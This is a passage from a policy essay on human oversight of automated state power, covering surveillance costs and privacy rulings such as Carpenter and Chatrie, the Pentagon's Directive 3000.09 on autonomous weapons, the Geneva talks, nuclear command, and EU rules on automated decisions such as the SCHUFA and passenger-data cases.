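The beeper saves some money but still requires two agents in a car around the clock. The GPS tracker requires two agents for two hours, to fit and later remove it, plus a monthly fee. Bankston and Soltani propose a rule of thumb for judges: if a new technique makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper than the old one, it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the law should create a new obstacle to replace the lost expense. Under this rule, using the GPS tracker violates that expectation, while using the beeper does not.

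Bankston and Soltani admit that their tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but the choice of baseline matters more. Even the cheapest phone tracking, at $30, is only eight times cheaper than GPS, at $240, so it would pass the test if GPS were the baseline. They avoid this result by treating the two as one generation of technology and comparing both with the beeper. A technique that became five times cheaper every few years might never fail the test unless judges kept going back to an older baseline.

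A more basic objection is that the high cost of surveillance protected murderers along with everyone else, and that efficient policing is good. Bankston and Soltani reply that they object only to a sudden growth in police power with no new legal check, not to efficiency itself. Their reply is strongest for mass surveillance. As the police track more people, the cost of adding one more approaches zero, so cost no longer forces them to choose whom to watch.

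These figures cover the cost of collecting data but not the cost of having somebody go through it afterwards, which is what AI reduces. According to AUSPUBLAW (2025), an Australian public law blog, Nevada planned to have AI read hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment cases and recommend a ruling, which would cut the process from three hours to five minutes. Intercepted messages are different material, but suppose the saving were similar. Spending three hours on each of 10,000 people's messages would take 30,000 hours of staff time and cost $1.5 million at $50 an hour. At five minutes each, it would cost about $42,000.

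Nevada's plan still has a human referee sign every decision, so requiring human approval doesn't keep the process as expensive as it was. American police also need a magistrate to approve each geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on phones that were near a crime scene. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Police may simply have been learning that the technique existed, but the need for approval clearly didn't hold the numbers down as the price of a five-car team once did.

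Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, accepts that a compulsory human decision can act as friction on state power, because each use of that power takes fewer resources when the state relies on machines alone. But a reviewer creates friction only by being slow, and an agency under pressure will look for ways to speed the reviewer up. A cap on numbers, or a rule that reserves a technique for serious crimes, is a more direct way to limit how many people the state watches.

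### Putting the pieces together

In an ordinary week, a person leaves records with a phone company, a bank, a pharmacy and a dozen apps. Few of these records reveal much alone, but someone who combines a purchase of vitamins, two visits to a clinic and a cancelled gym membership may work out that a woman is pregnant before her family knows.

The main American ruling on this problem is *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The UNC School of Government's *Carpenter v. United States* summarises a doctrine from the 1970s, under which people lose their legitimate expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a third party, such as a bank.

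The Supreme Court refused to extend that doctrine to phone location. People carry their phones everywhere, so location records show their visits to homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. A single record reveals little, but months of records can reveal much about a person's life. People don't share these records in any normal sense, because they can hardly take part in modern life without a phone. Police can also use the records to trace anyone's past movements, including those of people nobody suspected at the time.

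In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to a geofence warrant that had led police to a man charged with robbing a credit union. When the government argued that it had obtained only a couple of hours of his location data, the Court answered that the protection doesn't depend on the amount. Judges therefore don't have to decide how many days of location data reveal too much about a person's life, but the ruling is only about location. A file that mixes purchases, web visits and old addresses may contain no single item that a court would protect, so judges would still have to decide how much of that data is too much.

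Agencies can also buy data from brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. The FBI still buys location data from them, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Patel (2026) warns that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. Anthropic shared this fear when it refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance.

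In both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, police had demanded location records from a company, but the Court's reasons suggest that police should also need a warrant to buy them. A location file reveals just as much when police have bought it, and the phone's owner shared it no more willingly. A government lawyer could reply that a purchase compels nobody, and that people can't expect privacy in something any advertiser can buy. But advertisers can't arrest anyone, and if an agency may buy what it may not demand, it can avoid the warrant requirement by paying.

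Compiling a profile of someone is itself an intrusion, so a reviewer who sees only the finished profile is too late to prevent it. A judge who considers a warrant beforehand can prevent it, and so can limits on what data agencies may buy, combine and keep. Nobody can enforce those limits without knowing what data agencies have. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, wants Congress to make agencies disclose what data they buy and how they use it.

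Limits can also apply to the companies that hold the data. Techdirt reported that in June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with a regulator that had fined AT&T and Verizon over selling access to customers' locations. Google had gone further in July 2025, when it began storing location histories on users' own devices. It says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data, however good the police's reasons are.

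### People who can refuse

A surveillance agency with a large staff will probably employ some people who object to what it does. A clerk can deliberately lose a file, a translator can decline to transcribe a couple's private conversation, and an analyst can go to a newspaper. Current and former officials told the New York Times that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, had been eavesdropping on people in the United States without warrants, and the newspaper revealed this in December 2005.

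Software reduces the number of employees who might expose an abuse. Citron reports in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that Florida cut one department's staff by 43% after automating public benefits, and that Texas expected to shed 60% of the workers who decide who is eligible. The US Army targeting cell of 20 people that matched one of 2,000 suggests that intelligence staffs might shrink much further. If each employee independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing an abuse, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 86% with 2,000 employees and about 2% with 20.

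This calculation overstates the protection a large staff provides, because colleagues influence each other and agencies try to hire loyal people. COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret campaign against political dissenters, ran for 15 years before burglars exposed it by stealing files from a field office in 1971. Automation doesn't prevent leaks either, because a leak takes only one person, and software may give that person access to more secrets than any clerk had. In July 2026 Techdirt described a leaked list of the surveillance tools available to US immigration officers, which include facial recognition apps and location data harvested from phones.

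Automation does more damage to the other kind of refusal, in which people stop the work by not doing it. Ten translators can delay an operation by walking out, but not if software does the translating. A single official who approves the software's output is a poor substitute, because a superior can quickly replace that official. To preserve this kind of refusal, an agency would need people at several stages who can decline to continue, and a law that protects them when they do. Fixed limits also help, because an employee who refuses an order is in a much stronger position if the order breaks a written rule.

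### Reasons and appeal

The core of due process in American law is that the state must notify people of its decision and give them a chance to be heard. Citron argues that automation undermines both. The US No Fly list labelled people as terrorists without telling them. Benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so nobody could retrace it. When people did get a hearing, hearing officers tended to presume that the computer was right.

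An expert witness could explain how the program went wrong. But courts weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against its benefit, and one person's claim rarely justifies an expensive expert, even if the same fault has harmed thousands of others. Citron therefore wants officials to partly replace hearings with investigations of the system itself.

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people are owed a human decision. He first questions what would count as one, because people choose the data and the goal of every decision-making system, so a machine decision always has some human input. He reasons that a demand for more than this must mean that a person should step in after the machine has classified somebody.

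Huq then argues that this often makes things worse. In two studies he cites, probation officers who overruled a risk-assessment tool made its predictions less accurate overall. After the Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and in some places almost doubled.

Huq also discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, until a conscientious official looked into it. He argues that a right of appeal would also attract people whom the system had correctly refused, and that a reviewer couldn't reliably tell them from Taylor. Wealthier and better-informed people would probably appeal most. He would rather give everyone a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", based on sound data and meeting the industry's standards,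 with audits of the whole system. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, dispute the premise that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement. They argue that decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq partly agrees, since he excludes from his own argument decisions with a moral component, too little past data or no measurable outcome. Much of surveillance falls under these exclusions. How much suspicion justifies reading someone's mail, for example, is a moral question. Outcomes are also hard to measure. Probation services eventually learn who reoffends, but an intelligence agency seldom finds out whether the person it flagged was planning anything, so it can't easily show that its software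 is well calibrated.

Calibration also does not address the fear of a system that works, since software that ranked citizens by disloyalty could be very well calibrated. Huq recognises that machine learning may give the state too much power over its subjects, but doubts that scattered individuals could correct this by exercising a right. He suggests breaking up concentrations of power directly. On this point, his scepticism about human decisions supports restraint.

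The paper *The right to human decision* distinguishes three versions of the right: to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, to opt out of machine decisions, and to insist that machines take no part in certain kinds of decision. Governments with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed the right in some form. Opting out makes little sense for a suspect. Contesting works only for people who know about the decision, which secret surveillance prevents. Excluding machines is a limit on use, and it protects people who never learn they were watched.

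After the state bars someone from a flight or cuts off their benefits, it owes them an explanation and a chance to respond. This is the strongest argument for having a human reviewer in surveillance, provided that the reviewer hears from the person affected and can reverse the decision.

### If only a machine reads it

Within a week of the Times report, the federal appeals judge Richard Posner argued in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005) that a machine can't invade anyone's privacy by collecting and processing data, because a computer "is not a sentient being". He added that the first sifting by computer protects privacy, since it keeps most messages from reaching an intelligence officer. The Manhattan Institute's *Computers Can't Eavesdrop* similarly argues that the word "eavesdropping" applies only once a person attends to the results.

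This argument has some merit. Freedom to Tinker's *Twenty-First Century Wiretapping* points out that Google used to choose the advertisements in Gmail by scanning the text of people's emails, and that no person at the company read them. Many people used Gmail anyway, and most would have been far more upset to learn that an employee was reading their emails.

The privacy scholar Daniel Solove replied to Posner on TeachPrivacy that if surveillance invades privacy only when a human is watching, the government could put cameras in every home as long as only computers watched. He argued that Posner had ignored the power this would give the state, the scope for abuse, and the effect on what people dare to say. Solove also noted that in a 2004 case about hospital records, Posner himself had ruled that disclosing them would invade patients' privacy even if nobody could identify the patients.

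The best reply may be in Posner's own testimony to Congress the next year. In *How to Make Warrantless Electronic Surveillance Accountable Without Endangering National Security*, Posner (2006) said that people dislike being overheard by strangers mainly because they fear what the strangers might do to them with the information. If so, it doesn't matter much whether the listener is sentient. In 2005 the software picked out a few messages, and no harm could follow until an officer read them. Software can now read a message, predict its author's plans and flag the author for a long airport search before any person has looked at the message. Posner's first test would not count this as an invasion of the traveller's privacy, even though it results in the kind of harm the traveller feared.

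Posner proposed mostly limits and high-level supervision as safeguards. Officials who used intercepted messages for anything except national security, narrowly defined, would face long prison sentences, and the scheme would expire after five years. He rejected warrants for these searches because the government would be looking for unknown terrorists and couldn't show grounds to suspect anyone specific. If the law required only a belief that an interception might be useful, judges would have no basis for refusing and the warrant would be a "figleaf". His point holds for human approval in general, since reviewers can refuse only if they have a standard to apply.

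Solove doubts that the limit would hold, because officials can stretch "national security" to cover ordinary crimes such as drug trafficking. Posner's plan would also have barred lawsuits over the existing NSA programme, removing one way to find out whether officials were doing this.

### The reviewer as another pair of eyes

If being read by a person is worse than being scanned by a machine, human review itself harms privacy. Huq adds that it can be humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine your flaws, perhaps with a grudge, and that a machine's indifference may be easier to bear.

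Suppose software scans ten million messages a day and flags 1,000 of them. If every flag must be checked by a person, reviewers will read 1,000 private messages a day, many of them from people who have done nothing wrong. To learn what the software misses, reviewers must also read some of the messages it didn't flag. A sample of one in 10,000 would expose about 1,000 more messages a day, nearly all of them innocent.

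An agency can make human review less intrusive by showing reviewers less. Under Google's procedure for geofence warrants, police first received location data without names, then narrowed the list, and learned names only at the end. In Chatrie's case, they received three names. But even without a name, a trail that ends at the same house every night will usually identify someone.

It also helps to require human review only when a flag would lead to action. The agency can delete other flagged messages unread. If a flag would lead to a police stop or an arrest, having one officer read the message first is a smaller intrusion than either, and most innocent people would surely prefer it.

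No arrangement of reviewers can settle how much an agency should scan. The more it collects, the more private material its reviewers have to read to supervise the software properly. Limiting collection reduces both the scanning and the reading. If an agency may scan only the messages of people named in a warrant, its reviewers have far fewer flags to check and no reason to open anyone else's messages.

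## What military rules require of commanders and operators

Soldiers work from written policy, so official texts are a good record of which arguments for human judgement governments have accepted. The texts also assign duties to particular people at particular times, which philosophers rarely do. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is unusually detailed. It covers both weapons that choose their own targets and weapons that attack only targets a person has chosen.

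### The American directive

Designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates one must do so "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

The Pentagon doesn't define the "appropriate" level of human judgement it requires. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" "a flexible term" and says no single level suits every weapon. People must judge how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to control it manually. A commander may therefore meet the standard before the weapon finds its first target.

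The directive is much more definite about who has to check what.

| When | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Verify that the design allows for human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target |
| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman | Verify that people have demonstrated this judgement with the finished system, that testing was realistic and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon |
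| Before operators use it | The military services | Certify that operators know what the system can do and how to use it lawfully |
| In operations | Regional and other combatant commanders | Use the weapon only as its designers, testers and approvers intended |

All three officials must approve, and a refusal stops the project. Approval lapses, and the weapon must go through both reviews again, if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. Engineers may retrain an AI model many times a year, so how often a weapon is reviewed again depends heavily on how officials interpret "substantially".

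The directive requires a weapon to finish its attack within a period and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or request more input from the operator. But the commander chooses the period and area, and the directive sets no maximum for either. It also doesn't reserve any kind of target for human decision. A weapon that selects people must go through the senior review, whereas the ICRC would ban it.

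The US directive also doesn't require that an operator always be able to override an autonomous weapon. It requires clear procedures for deactivating a system's functions, but its definition of an autonomous weapon covers weapons that operators can override but isn't limited to them. The Congressional Research Service confirms that US policy doesn't prohibit fully autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article on the American position published by a centre at the West Point military academy, describes a stricter policy than the directive sets out, in which operators must keep the ability to override the system.

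The Pentagon also accepts that some attacks will go wrong. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and it notes that a weapon could reach the lowest possible risk only by never attacking anything. This is close to the tolerance level that Simpson and Müller borrowed from engineering, but they wanted regulators to set the level and answer for it, and the directive gives no figure.

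### What skips the senior review

Several kinds of weapon need no approval from the senior officials, although they must still pass testing and allow for human judgement. The largest group is semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular column of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a given model do not.

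This makes the classification depend on how the crew uses a weapon. If a crew identifies an enemy frigate and fires a missile that guides itself to the target, the missile counts as semi-autonomous, provided the crew follows procedures that make it likely that no other ship will be in view when the missile's sensor switches on. If the crew sends the same missile over the horizon to attack any frigate of that class, the missile counts as an autonomous weapon, and senior officials must have approved it.

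The second exemption is for defence. An operator-supervised weapon can skip the review if it protects a crewed ship, vehicle or base from attacks that are too fast or too numerous, and if it fires only at objects. The Phalanx gun in its automatic mode fits this description. A supervised weapon that protects a drone or an uncrewed boat is also exempt if it fires only at objects. The Pentagon also exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, which seem to include some jammers.

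These exemptions are sensible on the whole. Incoming missiles rarely resemble anything civilian, and a sailor who had to approve each shot might be too slow to save the ship. The waiver is the weakest point, because it lets the deputy secretary of defense set aside the senior review for any weapon in cases of "urgent military need", and such requests are most likely in wartime. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report every waiver to it, and to report any change to the directive within 30 days.

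### A rewrite that nobody outside has seen

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directs national security agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to make sure their AI is controllable, meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action. It doesn't specify which aim takes priority when they conflict, for example when a second review would delay a weapon by six months.

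Senator Gallego, a Democrat, asked the Pentagon whether 90 days left enough time to study the danger that American troops could be harmed by their own weapons (Gallego 2026). He added that a host country might close its bases or airspace to US forces after such an accident, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system.

The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to be public, so outsiders can still read only the 2023 version. The new text may not differ much. The Pentagon's last revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, but Breaking Defense, a trade publication, found that the additions imposed no major new limits. Meanwhile, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials are pressing ahead with the new autonomous warfare command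 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in the autumn.

The Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, issued an AI strategy in January that points towards fewer internal obstacles, under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). *Supercharging Innovation at the War Department* (Dallas Express, 2026) reports that the strategy directs procurement officials to favour models capable of lawful military use "without ideological constraints". In its later dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Pentagon insisted on access for "any lawful use".

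The law of armed conflict requires attackers to verify targets and weigh civilian harm, but it doesn't specify how long an operator must have to decide, what the screen must show or which officials must approve a new weapon. In the United States, those details come mostly from Pentagon policy. The ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), addressed to the two congressional committees that oversee the armed forces, objects that officials can rewrite the Pentagon's directive at any time without a vote in Congress.

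Officials may not need to rewrite the directive to waive its senior review. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes a new Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. The senior review is such a requirement. But the directive lets only the deputy secretary waive it, and it is unclear which rule would apply if the board disagreed.

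Congress could close this gap by putting the review into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would do so and partly define "appropriate" human judgement. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Senators from both parties accepted the draft in committee in June. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so its backers evidently see firmer oversight as a condition for using more of these systems. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still pressing Congress to include such protections in the final bill.

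### Why targeting software mostly escapes

Maven suggests targets, and a person orders the strike. Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", so, oddly, it can cover target suggestion in one system but not in another. If a missile launcher's own software points out possible targets to its crew, the directive covers it and requires testing, training and a readily understandable display. A separate program that points out targets to an entire headquarters may face none of those requirements.

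There are understandable reasons for drawing a line between weapons and planning software. A missile is tested on a range and enters service on a set date, so officials have something definite to approve. Planning software may change every few weeks, and it harms nobody until a person acts on its output. The drafters presumably regarded that person as the safeguard, but they didn't ask whether the person has time to look at the footage or knows how often the software is wrong.

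The law of armed conflict binds whoever orders a strike using targeting software. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which cover all its AI, also require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to be able to switch off a system that doesn't work as intended. But no official has to certify, before the software goes into use, that its users can do both.

Members of the House of Representatives want to extend the directive. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, their draft would cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, including the choice of targets and munitions. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls this a "big change". He says a traditional planning staff has many people with different expertise who check one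 another, while an AI planner may consider the same factors without anyone being able to see how. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, favours congressional oversight but worries that lawmakers will be slow to loosen the controls as the software improves.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would have a similar effect by treating the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system, which would make it subject to the existing review. The House wording is broader, perhaps too broad, because even a weather forecast can materially influence a decision to bomb. A workable rule would need to separate software that nominates targets from software that only informs the staff, and language models used for both make that harder each year.

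### Britain and NATO

In Britain, by contrast, JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on "dependable" AI, applies to all AI in defence, whether or not it is part of a weapon, so it covers targeting software. Because the same document has to suit both logistics programs and missiles, much of it concerns risk assessment and who is responsible for it, and relatively little concerns the moment when somebody approves a strike.

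Since 2022, Britain has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase hardly more precise than the American one. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, ministry-funded researchers try to work out what the British phrase requires at each stage of a system's life, but they warn readers not to take their paper as government policy.

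NATO's six principles for the use of AI in defence call for systems that are lawful, reliable, governable, explainable and traceable, for people to be accountable for them, and for efforts to limit bias. The alliance applies these principles to autonomous systems and regards them as a common baseline, which helps allies use each other's equipment. The principles are so general that a member seems unlikely to admit breaking one.

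A research group under the NATO Science and Technology Organization's panel on human factors and medicine has been more specific about the human role. Its report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), was released in January 2026. According to Nordic Defence Sector's summary, *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the group found broad agreement that meaningful human control is necessary and offered a model of how different methods of control interact. This approach fits the evidence better than treating control as a single approval, since poor training can cancel the benefit of a good display. The report is research and doesn't bind anybody, but it is notable that NATO's scientists adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" when the alliance's most powerful member refuses to endorse it.

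### The argument in Geneva over one word

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that bans blinding lasers. By March 2026 a group of government experts was negotiating a working text that would require "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life. The Lieber Institute reports that more than 70 states supported a binding standard based on either that wording or "meaningful human control".

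The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It objects generally that a fixed formula can't suit every weapon. A system that shoots down drones over a base may need less human input during operation than a munition that circles over a city searching for a target.

That is true, but the working text allows for it. "Context-appropriate" is about as flexible as "appropriate", and neither specifies how many minutes a commander must spend. The disagreement is over "control". Investigators can check whether a commander had control by finding out what the weapon could detect, whether anyone could stop it and how far it could travel. Good faith is about the commander's state of mind, so an officer can meet that standard by sincerely trusting a badly designed weapon that kills people by mistake.

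According to the Lieber Institute, the United States further argues that existing law already requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precaution, that fixed standards would handicap forces that observe them against enemies that don't, and that commanders, operators and designers remain accountable in any case. The first argument doesn't specify when the judgement must take place, which is what the other states want to settle. The second is more serious, because nobody can reliably tell from inspecting an enemy drone whether a person approved its last attack. The third holds only if people remain accountable when they lose control, which Sparrow disputed in 2007.

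China's position is less strict than it sounds. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In 2022 it listed five features of an "unacceptable" weapon, including the absence of human control during the whole task, the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started, and an ability to learn in ways that exceed what people expect. The natural reading seems to be that a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, in which case the ban would not cover a weapon that can be switched off.

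Russia holds that existing law is enough. It argued in a 2024 working paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

### What the Review Conference decided

The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Their Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST, a legal news service, reported that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia raised procedural objections as well as its argument about existing law.

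The conference instead gave the government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only after it is drafted whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended this as a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had put an immediate treaty mandate out of reach. The ICRC said it "regrets" the failure to agree on a clear mandate for binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result diluted.

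Thöni has a minor point, because the experts can now write the instrument itself, whereas their previous mandate asked them to formulate only elements of one. A finished text with its legal status undecided would at least show which governments object to the content and which object to being bound by it. But the governments that blocked negotiations this time will have the same veto in 2028.

Many states support binding rules on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 supporters, but JURIST says more cautiously that these states support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up about three quarters of its members. The Congressional Research Service counts only about 30 countries that have called for a pre-emptive ban on the weapons.

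Supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. That treaty would have stronger wording, but the United States and Russia would almost certainly stay out, and most of the states likely to use these weapons at scale probably would too. The United States already has a voluntary alternative, its 2023 political declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by late 2024.

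Like the directive, the Geneva talks deal only with autonomous weapons, so they leave out targeting software. SIPRI, an arms research institute in Stockholm, notes that since 2023 governments have paid more attention to military AI as a whole, in the UN General Assembly, in the Security Council and at a separate series of summits. An international rule on targeting software might begin in these forums, though so far they have produced declarations rather than binding rules.

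### Nuclear weapons

Governments agree most readily on human control of the most destructive weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment two years earlier, but this was China's first. The leaders' statement was one sentence long and included no definitions or means of checking compliance.

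Most of the visible follow-up has been in the US Congress. The *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, summarises a March bill that would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, because some command decisions are too consequential for machines, however good the technology is. The Senate committee's draft defence bill has a similar ban, which covers any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

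Nuclear powers can easily accept a rule that a human must make the decision to launch, because they give up little by following it. None is known to want a machine that launches by itself, and a president who has ten minutes to decide gains almost nothing by saving the last few seconds. The harder question is what the president hears during those ten minutes. If warning software reports 40 incoming missiles, a language model might draft the summary and rank the possible responses. A human would still decide, which would satisfy both the Lima statement and the Senate draft, but the machine would have shaped nearly everything the decision was based on.

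The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy went further, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, which would include the warning and the summary. In June 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill that would also ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, but the Senate committee left that ban out of its draft.

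### From the text to the field

A written rule has some reliable effects. Investigators know whose signature to look for. An officer ordered to use a weapon outside its approval can point to the paragraph that forbids it. Because the rule requires operators to be trained and software to be tested, the services also have to employ people to do that work or explain why they haven't.

The public record does not show whether the reviews stop bad weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that in October 2023, nine months after the revised directive took effect, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the senior review or would go through it. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed that the United States has developed a lethal autonomous weapon. Their silence is equally consistent with a strict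 review that has rejected several weapons, one that has approved everything, and one that hardly any weapon reaches because the services classify their projects as semi-autonomous. The Pentagon must send Congress a report on approvals and deployments every year until the end of 2029, so a few legislators may know which of these is true.

Even a published list of approvals would provide little information about how operators behave in combat. Reviewers can establish that a trained person on a test range understood the display and stopped the weapon in time, but not what the same person will do after more than a week of war with 200 alerts waiting. The Lieber Institute is sympathetic to American flexibility but fears that the standard may become "more formal than substantive" unless the Pentagon adds minimum procedures for review and stricter control over high-risk functions.

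The Senate draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could show how the rules work in the field. The draft would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two thirds.

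## What privacy and surveillance law requires of human reviewers

Privacy law is more exact than military policy, which mostly leaves officials and commanders to decide how much human judgement is enough. This is partly because people can sometimes challenge a decision in court, where judges must settle whether a human really made it. The rules differ on when a person must be involved, what that person must be able to do, and who checks compliance.

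### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

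A lender could pay a clerk to click "confirm" on every automated refusal and claim that the decisions were not "solely" automated. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities rules this out by requiring a reviewer who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a less obvious way to avoid the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have got an explanation from either company, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty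 to tell her.

The Court relied on a finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Judges can measure how often decisions follow the score, but a high rate is ambiguous. A reviewer who agrees with the software 98% of the time may be approving its outputs with little scrutiny, or may be carefully checking software that is right 98% of the time. Telling the two apart would require looking at what the reviewer does when the software is wrong.

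The GDPR doesn't cover police work on crime. A separate EU directive forbids police from making solely automated decisions that seriously harm someone, unless a law allows it and gives the person at least the right to human intervention. The SCHUFA reasoning should apply to the directive too, because its wording is close to Article 22's. Under that reasoning, if officers search every traveller whom a program scores above 80, the score is in effect the decision to search.

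### Flags from mass data

French law allowed the intelligence services to require telecoms companies to run automated analysis on their customers' traffic and location data, looking for patterns that might indicate terrorism. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice accepted such analysis only while a state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. A court or an independent body must be able to review whether that threat exists. Because the analysis will produce errors, a person must also re-examine each positive result "by non-automated means" before the authorities take any measure against the individual, such as tracking their phone in real time.

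The Court said much more about the reviewer's job in 2022, in case C-817/19. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, had challenged the EU's directive on passenger data. The directive has airlines send booking records to special police units, which compare them with databases and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. It already required reviewers to check every match individually, and they were rejecting most of them. The judges upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it strictly.

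On their reading, states must give reviewers objective criteria for checking whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and for spotting discrimination. This answers Posner's complaint that a reviewer without a standard has no basis for refusing anything. The units must document their reviews so that others can check them, and the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the automated result.

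The Court also excluded self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight they give to each one, without human intervention or review. It reasoned that criteria the software can rewrite are not "pre-determined". It also reasoned that if nobody can work out why a program flagged a passenger, the individual review becomes pointless and the passenger can't effectively challenge the result in court.

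The first reason covers only software that keeps changing its own criteria, so it doesn't apply to a model that engineers train on old bookings and then freeze. The second reason does apply to a frozen model if nobody can explain its output. The narrower reading, which bans only software that changes its own criteria, is closer to the Court's words, but it would let an agency install a new model every week that is just as hard to understand. On the broader reading, an agency may not use software whose results its reviewers can't understand, which would rule out many of the language-model agents that worry Davidovic. The judgment concerns passenger data, though, and doesn't ban such software elsewhere.

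### Europe's ban on live facial recognition

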